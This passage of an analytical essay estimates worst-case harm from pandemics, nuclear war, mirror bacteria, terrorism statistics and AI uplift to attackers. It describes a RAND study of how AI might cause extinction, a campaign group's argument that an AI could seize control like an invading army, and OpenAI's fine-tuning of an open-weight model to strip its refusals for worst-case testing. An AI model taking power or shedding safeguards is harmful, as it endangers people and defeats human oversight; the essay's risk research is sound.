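Most of the uncertainty comes from the assumed fractions. If one in a hundred had the training and one in a hundred of those had the skill, the 2021 method would give 200 people. Each estimate also starts from the number of people with degrees, and no one has tested how many of them would succeed. DiEuliis, Berger and Gronvall's objection about horsepox applies here, because a doctorate in a related field does not guarantee experience with the work.

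The number is probably growing, though. According to Esvelt, a typical advance in biotechnology takes about a year to spread from the leading laboratory to others, five years to reach undergraduates, and 12 or 13 years to reach high-school students. If the relevant techniques followed that pattern, the need for tacit knowledge would only delay the spread of the capability. AI models might shorten the delay by giving beginners expert help.

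Failed programmes partly support the sceptics. The cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and a graduate-trained virologist, Seiichi Endo, who ran its biological weapons programme from 1990. Its biological attacks are not known to have killed anyone. Esvelt reasonably cites Endo as evidence that skilled people are willing to commit mass murder, but his case also shows that a willing and trained person can fail.

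However, a failed attack with a non-contagious agent is weaker evidence about attacks with a contagious one. Attackers who use a non-contagious agent have to produce a lot of it, keep the quality high, and expose many people to it, and they can fail at any of these tasks. Most of a contagious agent is produced in the bodies of the people it infects. The attackers would still need a virus that spreads well, which is why so much of Esvelt's argument depends on nobody identifying one.

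### Would anyone use it?

The usual argument that nobody would start a pandemic is that a virus that spreads well will eventually reach the attackers' country, their families and probably the attackers themselves. Esvelt agrees that this makes such a virus nearly useless to a powerful state, which would also find it too slow to help much in a war. A government could try to vaccinate its own people first, but he expects foreign intelligence agencies would notice.

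The risk to a state's own citizens does not always deter it from making biological weapons. The Soviet programme made smallpox by the ton despite that risk. Esvelt accepts that states sometimes act against their own interests, but he is more concerned about what he calls zealots, who want mass death for its own sake and so would not care whom the virus killed. He counts more than 1,000 of them, but says that most could not do original research.

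Esvelt has put the chance of deliberate misuse at 1% a year once a suitable virus is publicly known, which would give about a 40% chance of at least one attack over 50 years. Nobody has measured the yearly figure, but it can be compared with other assumptions. Bostrom thought it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass destruction. At a rate of one in a million, 30,000 skilled biologists would include 0.03 such people on average, if biologists were as likely to do so as everyone else. Such a person would need about a one-in-three chance of succeeding each year for the yearly risk to reach 1%. If only 5,000 people had the skills, the yearly risk would be at most about 0.5%, even if every attempt succeeded within a year.

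By this estimate, 1% is rather high, but the assumption that skill and willingness are unrelated may be wrong. Someone who wanted to cause a pandemic could study biology for that purpose, and a group could recruit a biologist, as Aum did. But screening and the demands of a scientific career might make skilled people less likely than average to attack.

Forecasters have given lower numbers. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses forecasts from superforecasters, which imply a 0.08% yearly chance of a genetically engineered pandemic, and from experts in the field, which imply 0.58%. These forecasts concern a different event from Esvelt's figure, which assumes that scientists have already identified a natural virus that would work.

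Even if 1% is right, the conclusion depends on how bad the attack would be. A 1% yearly chance of another Covid-19, with seven million deaths, adds 70,000 expected deaths a year. Esvelt lists five natural pandemics since 1889 that each killed more than a million people, or about one every 26 years. If each killed seven million, natural pandemics would cause about 270,000 expected deaths a year. Research that prevented more than about a quarter of those deaths would save more lives than the misuse would be expected to take.

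Esvelt answers that an attacker with a list of viruses could start many pandemics at once, perhaps more than would occur naturally in a century. Ten pandemics as deadly as Covid-19 would raise the expected deaths from misuse to 700,000 a year, far more than the research could prevent. The case against publishing therefore depends more on this larger, unprecedented attack than on comparing one virus with one warhead. Esvelt writes that the collapse of society is not "even especially likely", but thinks a tiny chance is too much to tolerate.

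He recommends delaying the spread of dangerous knowledge while governments build better ways to detect outbreaks and protect essential workers. He also estimates that thorough screening of orders for synthetic DNA could reduce unauthorised access more than a hundredfold. If the risk of misuse fell in proportion, an annual risk of 1% would become 0.01%.

### Could any of these kill everyone?

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, led a study in 2025 of whether AI could cause human extinction. Most of the limits it found would apply to any attacker. Vermeer describes the method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They then tried to disprove this by looking for one involving nuclear weapons, pathogens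 or changes to the climate. They examined only whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would want to.

They found no plausible way for nuclear weapons to cause human extinction. Even if an attacker launched all of the world's 12,000-plus warheads, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would most likely leave survivors. Warheads aimed at the places with the most material to burn would still produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland. This agrees with the famine study, in which the largest war leaves 5.3 billion people without food but roughly a billion with some.

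Pathogens were harder to rule out as a cause of human extinction than nuclear weapons. If everyone on Earth caught a disease that killed 99.99% of its victims, more than 800,000 people would survive, and Vermeer thinks that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. An attack would have to kill 99.99994% of the world's eight billion people to leave only 5,000 alive.

Infecting everyone would be difficult too. By the final-size equation, a disease that each case initially passes to three others would miss about 6% of the population, or 480 million people, even if nobody took precautions. The RAND team thought somebody could probably design a combination of pathogens with a death rate close to 100%, but that an attacker would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. The full report, quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025),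 says the team could not determine whether this was a likely extinction risk and "cannot rule out the possibility".

The forecasts mentioned above imply that if a genetically engineered pandemic occurred, it would have a 0.2% chance of causing extinction according to superforecasters and a 3.9% chance according to experts. The forecasters counted any fall in the population below 5,000 as extinction.

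The third scenario, which surprised the team, involves industrial gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the world's annual plastic production, could make the whole planet too hot to live on. The team called this a true extinction threat and a possible disproof of the hypothesis, although they could not see exactly how AI would help. The harm depends on tonnage, as with a stockpile, and the attacker would have to run an enormous chemical industry for years without being stopped.

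These results are less comforting than they may sound, because an attack that killed 99% of humanity would not count as extinction. According to the report, threats could also occur together, and the survivors of one catastrophe would be more vulnerable to the next.

In *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on these dangers, rejected the conclusion. It argued that nothing would restrict an advanced AI to the three methods the team had studied, and that people who seize power rarely need to kill all their opponents. The Netherlands had nine million inhabitants and surrendered in 1940 after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 of them, or about one in 8,000. In the group's view, an AI that had taken control in a similar way could then take as long as it liked to kill everyone.

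The group is right that a failed search for a scenario doesn't establish an upper bound, just as Kaplan and Garrick's critics were right that no list of accidents is complete. One reader replied that the critics should then describe a method that RAND had missed. The argument about Rotterdam is a separate one about who would rule afterwards. A government killing its subjects over many years is not a single attack, and whether such killing could happen does not change the physical limits on one release or one nuclear war.

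### Mirror bacteria and the missing ceilings

Every epidemic considered so far would eventually run into limits, because hosts become immune or die, the pathogen infects only certain species, and doctors develop treatments. **Mirror bacteria**, which are hypothetical, might avoid most of these limits. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves, but life on Earth uses almost entirely one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout.

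Scientists were once excited about making mirror bacteria. In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest ideas for the US National Science Foundation to fund, and mirror bacteria were a leading candidate, according to Stephen Ornes's 2026 magazine feature *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*. Ornes also reports that the charity Open Philanthropy began paying Esvelt that year to study biological risks, including mirror life.

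In December 2024 an international group of scientists, some of whom had previously hoped to make a mirror bacterium, warned in *Science* that nobody should create one without convincing evidence that it would be safe. Immune systems, and the viruses and microbes that prey on bacteria, usually recognise their targets by molecular shape, so they might fail to detect or destroy a mirror bacterium. In its *Technical Report on Mirror Bacteria*, the group considers it plausible, even likely, that a sufficiently robust one could spread through the environment and infect people and an exceptionally wide range of animals and plants.

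If that is right, the final-size equation could not be used to estimate the harm, because these bacteria could keep multiplying in soil, water and other species. Defenders might not be able to stop them. John Glass, one of the scientists who issued the warning, said in Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that none of the group had thought of a countermeasure effective enough to save the biosphere.

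Food is the most obvious remaining limit. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* notes that a mirror bacterium would start at a disadvantage because it could use fewer of the nutrients around it. Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, thinks such an organism would be at a "gross competitive disadvantage" and would not survive well.

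A mirror bacterium might still spread even if it grew slowly. Suppose ordinary bacteria in a pond double every day and predators eat half of them every day, so their numbers stay the same. If a mirror bacterium doubles only once every ten days but nothing eats it, one cell becomes about a billion in 300 days. It would die out, however, if competitors left it too little food to double at all. The disagreement is largely about whether the lack of enemies would make up for the lack of food, and nobody can settle it by observation because no mirror bacterium exists.

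*Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a news article by KZ24 from October 2026, reports that British government science advisers also said the reversed structure might help a bacterium escape the immune system but make it worse at infecting ordinary cells. For now, mirror bacteria do not qualify as a worst credible case, because nobody has taken the first step of making one and several later steps rest on inference. The same is true of Freitas's microscopic machines, but biologists understand how bacteria work much better than engineers understand how such machines would.

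The scientists who gave the warning thought the technology was at least a decade away, and Noema's *The Doomsday Organism* puts most expert estimates at one to three decades. But the Harvard geneticist George Church thinks someone mischievous enough could already make a start from published work.

By 2026 governments and research bodies had begun to discuss how to prevent anyone from making a mirror organism. The National Academies published the proceedings of a workshop, *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), and the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers warned that creating one could be catastrophic. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) argue in a RAND report, *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, that governments must act before the first organism exists, because containment and defence might be impossible afterwards. They treat countermeasures as a limited fallback.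 They also advise against secrecy, which could lead rival countries to suspect one another and start a race.

Few of the scientists involved want to ban mirror molecules, some of which could make long-lasting drugs. They propose drawing the line at a cell that can live and reproduce. Any such rule would need China's agreement as well as America's, since a single laboratory anywhere could endanger everyone. RBC-Ukraine's *Дзеркальне життя* reported in October 2026 that mirror organisms had appeared in US government documents on dangerous research, and that a ban was due to be on the agenda when Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in September.

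## What the record of past attacks can and cannot limit

Before 11 September 2001, no attack in a terrorism database going back to 1968 had killed more than about 500 people. The attacks that day killed nearly 3,000. Anyone who had treated the largest earlier attack as the worst case would have been wrong by a factor of more than five. The largest attack so far is a lower bound on the worst case, because it has already happened, but it isn't an upper bound. How far a future attack might exceed it depends on how quickly attacks become rarer as they get bigger.

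### Heavy tails and record sizes

The tallest person in a large crowd is less than twice the average height, and one more person barely changes the average. Deaths in attacks, wars and epidemics behave very differently. Their sizes often come close to a **power law**, in which the share of events that reach size x is

share = (x/m)^(−a)

Here m is the smallest event the law covers, and a is the **tail exponent**. A smaller exponent means a heavier tail. For terrorist attacks that kill at least ten people, a is about 1.4, so attacks ten times as large are about 25 times as rare. One in 25 of these attacks kills at least 100 people, and about one in 630 kills at least 1,000.

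The largest of n events is typically about as big as the size that one event in n reaches. Setting the share equal to 1/n gives

typical largest = m × n^(1/a)

With a = 1.4, the largest attack would be about five times as large if there were ten times as many attacks, and about 27 times as large if there were a hundred times as many, even if attackers became no more capable. This growth stops at any physical limit on the size of a single attack.

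The database contains roughly 1,100 attacks with at least ten deaths. For that many attacks, the formula gives a typical record of about 1,500 deaths. The actual record, 2,749 deaths in New York, is less than twice that.

Heavy tails also make averages unreliable. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) lists 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed at least 1,000 people. The average death toll is 4.9 million, but the median is 76,000. The Black Death accounts for about 39% of the deaths, and without it the average falls to 3 million. An insurer who set premiums from past losses of this kind would usually charge too little, because most samples don't include the rare event that dominates the total. If the tail exponent a is 1 or less, a power law has no finite average, and the sample average tends to keep rising as the sample grows.

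### The chance of an attack as large as September 11

In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2012) asked whether the 2001 New York attack was an outlier. They used 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007, and removed the New York attack so that it could not influence the answer. From the remaining attacks they drew a random sample of the same size, in which one attack could appear several times. They fitted a curve to the larger attacks in the sample and used it to calculate the chance that at least one attack in the period would kill 2,749 people or more, the death toll in New York. They repeated this 10,000 times and averaged the results.

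The data could not show which type of curve was right, so the study used three. Two of them, the stretched exponential and the log-normal, eventually fall faster than any power law, but within the range of the data they look much like one.

| Curve | Chance of at least one such attack, 1968–2007 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Power law from 10 deaths upwards | 30% | 20–41% |
| Power law, starting point also estimated | 35% | 18–67% |
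| Stretched exponential | 19% | 12–27% |
| Log-normal | 11% | 6–17% |

In the first row, each deadly attack has a chance of about 2.7 in 100,000 of being this large, so the at-least-one formula gives a 30% chance of at least one such attack among 13,274. Clauset and Woodard concluded that the size of the New York attack was not a statistical fluke. They got similar results using only earlier attacks, so analysts could in principle have made a similar estimate in advance. Their headline range of 11–35% understates the uncertainty. When they fitted separate curves for different types of weapon, the chance rose to 56%, with a range of 34–84%.

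Clauset and Woodard also forecast the chance of another attack this large in 2012–2021. The chance was 4–12% with 400 deadly attacks a year, 19–46% with 2,000, and 64–94% with 10,000. These forecasts assume that attacks are independent and that whatever produces them stays the same. Paddock (2013) notes in the journal's *Editorial* that other researchers questioned the independence assumption and the choice of model. Clauset and Woodard accept that changes in technology and politics will probably break the pattern in the long run.

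The method is useful for estimating how often attacks will reach a given size, but it can't determine the largest possible attack. A power law has no upper limit, so it gives a tiny but positive probability to an attack that kills more people than are alive. The database also consists mostly of attacks with conventional weapons such as guns and explosives, which can't show how far a contagious agent would spread. There have been only two major destructive computer worms since 2009, too few even to estimate how often such attacks will reach a given size.

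### Adding a maximum to the curve

Cirillo and Taleb found tail exponents of only about 0.6 for both wars and epidemics. At that value, if there were ten times as many epidemics, the largest would be expected to kill about 42 times as many people, or nearly 6 billion if the Black Death is the current largest. With a hundred times as many, the largest would kill about 240 billion, some 30 times the world's population. The power law must therefore stop holding somewhere between the death toll of the largest known epidemic and the population of the world.

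They first tackled this problem for wars. In *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015), they studied 565 conflicts since AD 1 that each killed more than 3,000 people, and assumed that no war could kill more than the 7.2 billion people then alive. They replaced each death toll x by a stretched value z. Leaving out a small correction for the minimum size, the formula is

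z = −H × ln(1 − x/H)

where H is the maximum. The stretching hardly affects any war on record. For example, 73 million deaths, their figure for the Second World War, become 73.4 million. But 3.6 billion deaths become 5 billion, 99% of humanity becomes 33 billion, and everyone becomes infinity. Cirillo and Taleb fitted a power law to the stretched values, which have no maximum, and then converted the result back into deaths. This gave a finite average, which they call the **shadow mean**.

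For wars that killed at least 145,000 people, after scaling past deaths to today's population, the shadow mean is 36.9 million deaths, about twice the sample average of 17.7 million. For epidemics that killed more than 200,000 people, the shadow mean is 20.1 million, compared with a sample average of 13.9 million.

The calculation corrects the impossible forecasts and shows how much too low a sample average could be. It doesn't provide a new worst case, because Cirillo and Taleb assumed the maximum rather than finding it in the data. Raising that maximum from 7.2 billion to 9 billion increases the shadow mean for wars to 40.4 million, even with the same war data.

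The physicist Álvaro Corral objected that the stretching formula is arbitrary. In *Finite-size scaling versus dual random variables and shadow moments* (2020), he tried several other ways of thinning the tail, using the same tail exponent for epidemics. Some cap deaths at the world's population, while others have no maximum but make the largest epidemics much rarer. The average death toll for epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths ranged from 2.6 million to 25.7 million, depending on the method. The highest figure came from Cirillo and Taleb's own formula, applied to a slightly simpler curve than theirs. Cutting off the power law at the world's population gave 17.9 million.

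Corral also found that the original formula makes near-total extinction oddly likely compared with slightly smaller disasters. In Corral's version, about one in 1,200 of these epidemics would kill more than 90% of humanity, and those would account for about a quarter of the average death toll. No epidemic in the data has come near that size, so a large part of the average comes from the choice of formula.

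A second objection is that the tail might not follow a power law. In *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (Corral, 2020), data simulated from a log-normal curve were indistinguishable from the real epidemic data. A log-normal has a finite average even without an imposed maximum. The list of epidemics is also badly incomplete. Between 735 and 1485 the only new entry is the Black Death, whereas since 2000 there has been about one every two years. Cirillo and Taleb had tested their result by changing every death toll by up to 20% and by leaving out up to seven epidemics at a time, and the tail stayed just as heavy. Corral replied that resampling can't correct for epidemics missing from the list.

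These are strong objections to the shadow mean as an estimate, but they don't make the sample average reliable. Corral thinks calculating an average from such data is pointless and that people should measure the risk some other way.

Cirillo and Taleb also argue that officials should not use epidemic models for precautionary decisions, because errors in the inputs compound. This is a fair warning about relying on a single forecast. But anyone looking for an upper limit on harm needs to understand why an outbreak stops, which a model such as the final-size equation can explain and a curve fitted to death tolls can't.

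### Has the risk stayed the same?

Fitting one curve to centuries of data assumes that the underlying risk has not changed much. Cirillo and Taleb found no trend in the number of large wars over the last 500 years. Wars that killed at least five million people were about 93 years apart on average. If such wars occur at random at that rate, there is a 52% chance of seeing none in 60 years, so a gap that long is poor evidence that the world has become more peaceful.

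Other researchers have found changes in the pattern of battle deaths. *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (Fagan, Knight and colleagues, 2019) detected shifts around the 1830s, 1910, 1950 and 1994. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) found some evidence that the risk of dying in battle had fallen since 1947. The psychologist Steven Pinker, who has argued that violence is declining, doesn't deny that war deaths have a heavy tail. He wrote *Fooled by Belligerence* in reply to an earlier essay by Taleb, and pointed out there that his book had spent a dozen pages on the heavy tail.

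Changes in the underlying risk matter more for misuse than for wars, because a new technology can, within a few years, change what one attacker can do. A curve fitted to earlier attacks would not include the new technology's effects until somebody had used it.

### What failed plots show

A list of completed attacks leaves out failed attempts. The Profiles of Incidents involving CBRN and Non-State Actors (POICN) database includes them, covering plots by groups and individuals to use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) gives the following counts. They include only plots with an apparent intent to release something, and exclude vague ideas and plots meant only as threats.

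| Type | Plots | Led to use | 100 or more casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 387 | 214 (55%) | 11 (3%) |
| Biological | 89 | 23 (26%) | 0 |
| Radiological | 42 | 3 (7%) | 0 |

Four of the biological plots caused at least ten casualties. The database does not contain every attack. It omits one from 1984, when a religious group in Oregon deliberately gave about 750 people food poisoning, although nobody died.

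Sceptics can reasonably use these figures to argue that misuse is hard. Everyone in the table wanted to carry out an attack, yet about three-quarters of the biological plots ended before any agent was used, and the rest caused few casualties. Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme also failed, despite its money and trained staff. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* offers the explanation that most people have no wish to commit terrorism, and those who do rarely have the expertise and resources that a deadly biological attack requires.

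The counterargument is that the plotters in the database lived when few people had the means to cause mass casualties. If more people acquire the skills, or can get expert help from AI, both the number of plots and the share that succeed could rise. Suppose that 100 plots produce three mass-casualty attacks. If the number of plots rose to 1,000 and the success rate rose from 3% to 10%, there would be 100 such attacks. An assessor who knew there would be 1,000 plots but used the old success rate would predict only 30.

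This reply shows that past failures don't limit future harm, but it isn't evidence that attacks have become easier. Finding that out requires testing whether people can now do things that earlier plotters could not. The table helps identify what to test. Lack of motive can't explain why these plots failed, so the obstacle must have been skill, materials, the police or the plotters' own second thoughts.

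None of the 89 biological plots caused at least 100 casualties, but 89 plots are too few to show that the true rate is near zero. If the rate were 3.3%, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing no such attack in the data. The data therefore can't rule out that biological plots cause this many casualties as often as chemical ones. The counts also don't separate contagious agents from others, so they provide little information about how many casualties a rare successful attack might cause.

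### What quiet years can prove

A long period without a disaster puts an upper limit on how likely the disaster is, but doesn't provide an estimate of its likelihood. Physicists ran into this distinction around 2000, when the Brookhaven laboratory was about to start a new particle collider. Some people feared that the collisions might create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would convert the matter it touched into more of itself until it had consumed the Earth.

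Two teams of physicists pointed out that cosmic rays cause collisions in nature similar to those in the collider. If these were dangerous, the Moon would not have survived for 4.5 billion years, and astronomers would see stars being destroyed far more often. One team inferred that the chance of the collider destroying the Earth during its ten-year life was below 2 in 100 million. The other team's limits ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 2 in 100 billion, depending on its assumptions.

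Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, stressed that these figures were bounds and not estimates. The true risk could be zero, and according to accepted theory it was. But anyone who relies on a bound alone must be willing to go ahead even if the true risk equals the bound. With six billion people alive, a 2 in 100 million chance of killing everyone amounts to 120 expected deaths, and a 1 in 100,000 chance to 60,000. Kent thought no government would have approved the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 people.

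The first team also said the collider could safely run for 500 million years. Their upper bound on the risk was 2 in 100 million for each ten-year period, so over 50 million such periods it allows for the Earth to be destroyed once on average. An early limit on the rate of reactor accidents had the same weakness, since it still allowed two accidents a year in a large fleet of reactors.

The physicists also had strong theoretical reasons to think that killer strangelets could not exist, and Kent did not dispute these. The second team considered these reasons sufficient by themselves. After Kent's criticism, it withdrew its claim that the bounds were reassuring.

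The bounds are far weaker for misuse. Suppose nobody has deliberately started a pandemic in the last 50 years. If the risk had been 5.8% a year, the chance of 50 years without a deliberate pandemic would have been only 5%, so higher risks are unlikely. But if the risk had been 1% a year, as Esvelt suggests for a time when a suitable virus is publicly known, that chance would have been 61%. At 0.08% a year, the superforecasters' estimate for a genetically engineered pandemic, it would have been 96%. The 50 years therefore provide little evidence for choosing between these two estimates, or between either of them and zero.

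Under Kent's rule, an assessor with no other evidence would have to plan for about a 6% chance of an attack each year. If each attack killed seven million people, as Covid-19 did, the expected toll would be about 400,000 deaths a year. Even this bound applies only to the past 50 years. It may not hold in the future because the number of people able to make a virus can change, unlike the laws of physics that protected the Moon and still apply to a collider.

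### The bet between Rees and Pinker

In 2017 the astronomer Martin Rees bet Pinker $400 that "bioterror or bioerror will lead to one million casualties in a single event". The event had to happen within a six-month period starting no later than the end of 2020. "Bioerror" covers accidents, so Rees could win without any misuse.

The Star's *The next global disaster is on its way, and we aren't ready* (2021) gave the Johns Hopkins figure of 1.8 million Covid-19 deaths in 2020 and declared that Rees had won the bet. The death toll was high enough, but Rees wins only if the virus escaped from a laboratory rather than passing naturally from animals to people, and scientists still disagree about which happened. UnHerd reported in 2021 that the deadline had passed with the bet unsettled.

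By December 2024 Rees and Pinker had still not settled their bet. The science writer Matt Ridley reported that the loser would pay a charity at the end of that month. He expected the loser to be Rees, although he believes that the virus came from a laboratory and that Rees should have won. In *Betting men*, a letter replying to Ridley, Pinker (2024) said that the principle that a scientist should keep changing his mind as evidence arrives conflicts with a bet's need for a fixed criterion and deadline. He said that arguments on both sides had influenced him.

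The bet would have been weak evidence about the size of the risk even if everyone agreed on the origin of Covid-19. If the yearly chance of such a disaster were 1%, Pinker would still have had a 96% chance of winning a four-year bet. A win for Rees would have been more informative about the worst case, because one confirmed laboratory escape that killed millions would prove that such a disaster is possible.

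## AI models as copyable help for attackers

Until recently, an attacker without the necessary skills had to learn them or find an expert willing to help. An AI model can supply some of that expertise, and the essential part of the model, its trained **weights**, is easy to copy.

A model's weights can't infect anyone or shut down a hospital by themselves. Somebody has to run the model and use it in an attack, which may also need materials, equipment and people. The worst case for a model is therefore the worst case of the attack it assists, adjusted for how much the model contributes to it.

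A model can increase the number of capable attackers, the harm per attack, or both. Suppose it raises the number of capable attackers from 100 to 10,000 and the maximum deaths per attack from 1,000 to 3,000. Expected deaths could rise 300-fold, but the worst single attack would kill only three times as many people.

*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for GovAI, mainly concerns an increase in the number of capable attackers. It assumes that AI raises the share of science graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and also helps them plan an attack. Under these assumptions, the yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0%. This adds 12,000 expected deaths a year, which implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. A separate abstract of the report gives a rise from 0.1% to 0.6% and about 10,000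 additional expected deaths a year, which implies two million per epidemic.

In both versions, the extra deaths come from epidemics becoming more likely, not larger. The report predicts greater damage if AI also helps people discover new viruses, because each attack could then also do more harm.

### What a copy of the weights leaves out

Copying a model's weights costs almost nothing, but running the model can be expensive. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla lists a set-up of 64 or more AI chips for it, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Most people who download such a model can't run it at home. Smaller models are easier to run but weaker. On one index of general ability, the best open-weight model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the top score, and the best that fits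 on a single chip scored 23 points below.

Computing power limits attackers less than plutonium does, because they can rent it and reuse it. It also becomes less of an obstacle over time. *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings from the AI research group Epoch AI, includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough to run on consumer hardware catch up with the best models within a year.

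Cheap computing also lets one attacker make many attempts. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had models attack a simulated company network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a long attempt cost about $85 with either of two hosted Anthropic models, $46 with the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with another, DeepSeek V4-Pro. With $10,000, an attacker could make about 118 attempts at the highest price or 8,400 at the lowest.

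But 8,400 attempts are of little use if the model always fails at the same step. GLM-5.2 typically stalled around step 11 of 32, and V4-Pro did worse than a hosted model released seven months earlier. The simulated network also had no defenders, whereas thousands of failed attempts on a real network would probably attract attention.

Downloading an AI model doesn't provide materials, laboratory equipment or the wish to hurt people. These matter a great deal for a biological attack, but a cyberattack may need only computing power and a target.

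### Withdrawing a hosted model

Developers keep the weights of a **hosted model** on servers they control, and users send requests over the internet. Developers can monitor these requests, ban users, improve the safeguards or switch the model off.

Kahn (2026) reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order forced Anthropic to disable both models for everyone late on 12 June. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that the Commerce Secretary later announced that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn". Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that Anthropic had restored worldwide access to Fable 5 by 1 July.

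The withdrawal could work because users had access to the models but not their weights. But it could only prevent further use. Anyone who had already used Mythos 5 to write a harmful program would still have the program.

The same order would have achieved much less against an open-weight model, because people who had already downloaded it could have kept running and sharing it. AISI notes that a developer who publishes a model's weights permanently loses the ability to monitor its use, ban users or withdraw it, and that users can remove the safeguards trained into it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues that this makes everything a developer does before release more important.

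Some open-weight models have few safeguards to remove. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks that the safety nonprofit SaferAI gave it in offensive hacking and in biology with both peaceful and harmful uses, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

The permanence of open weights is also one of their attractions, because no company or government can change a user's copy or take it away. A hospital can run the model without sending patients' data to anyone, and safety researchers can study its inner workings. A ban on open release would remove these benefits along with the danger.

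### How long hosted models stay ahead

A new ability in a hosted model usually reaches a downloadable, open-weight model within months. Sebastian Raschka, an engineer, measures this lag by finding when a hosted model first reached the open-weight model's score. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* gives the results. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's open-weight model, Ergo, was 175 days behind when it came out.

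The table compares this with other recent estimates.

| What the estimate covers | Source | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | Epoch AI | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Length of task a model can complete | Mozilla | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| General ability | Raschka | December 2026 | 3 months |
| Cybersecurity | AISI | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Cybersecurity | Epoch AI | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

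These lags mean modest differences in ability. Mozilla estimates that the length of task hosted models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. At that rate, a model 4.4 months behind them can handle tasks a little over half as long.

The measured lag also depends on whether the test questions are public. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found a lag of four to six months on public questions and eight to ten months on secret ones. Developers may have trained their models on the public questions, which would make open-weight models look better than they are.

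AISI found that open-weight models lagged by about four months on short hacking tasks and up to seven on long simulated attacks. For most of 2025, it had measured a lag of six to ten months. AISI warned that it could not tell from these results whether open-weight models would soon match the jump in ability that Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. By late October, there was some evidence that they were catching up. Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, had turned published Firefox security fixes into working exploits, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the update.

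For a worst-case estimate, hosting a model therefore mainly gives defenders time. Anthropic's models were unavailable for less than three weeks, whereas the lag before downloadable models catch up gives defenders several months. But someone who finds a dangerous ability in a hosted model should expect a downloadable model to have it within about a year, and probably sooner.

### OpenAI's test of its own open-weight model

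OpenAI faced this problem before it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Companies had usually tested whether an open-weight model refused dangerous requests, but such tests are a poor measure of what an attacker could do after modifying the model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore made the larger gpt-oss model as dangerous as they could and then tested it.

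They imagined an attacker with technical expertise and at least a million dollars for computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They then trained private versions that no longer refused requests and were as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity. They compared these with o3, a hosted OpenAI model, and with three Chinese open-weight models.

In the biology tests, models had to find mistakes in laboratory procedures, answer questions about practical know-how and plan the stages of an attack. The modified model scored one point higher than o3 on practical know-how and lower on the other three internal tests. It did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in procedures. On four further tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 with web access.

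The extra training helped much less with cybersecurity. The modified model scored below o3 on every test, and none of the models completed any simulated network attack without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the modified model would need 367 attempts at each problem to solve 75% of a set of professional hacking puzzles. An attacker searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay hidden on a live network probably could not.

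OpenAI's policy rates a model "High" in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's safety advisory group concluded that the modified model did not reach "High" in either field.

"Worst-case" here describes the model's ability. The study doesn't estimate deaths or financial damage, and it doesn't set an upper bound on ability. Wallace and colleagues say larger training sets or better tools might have produced a more capable model, and attackers can keep trying with tools invented after the release.

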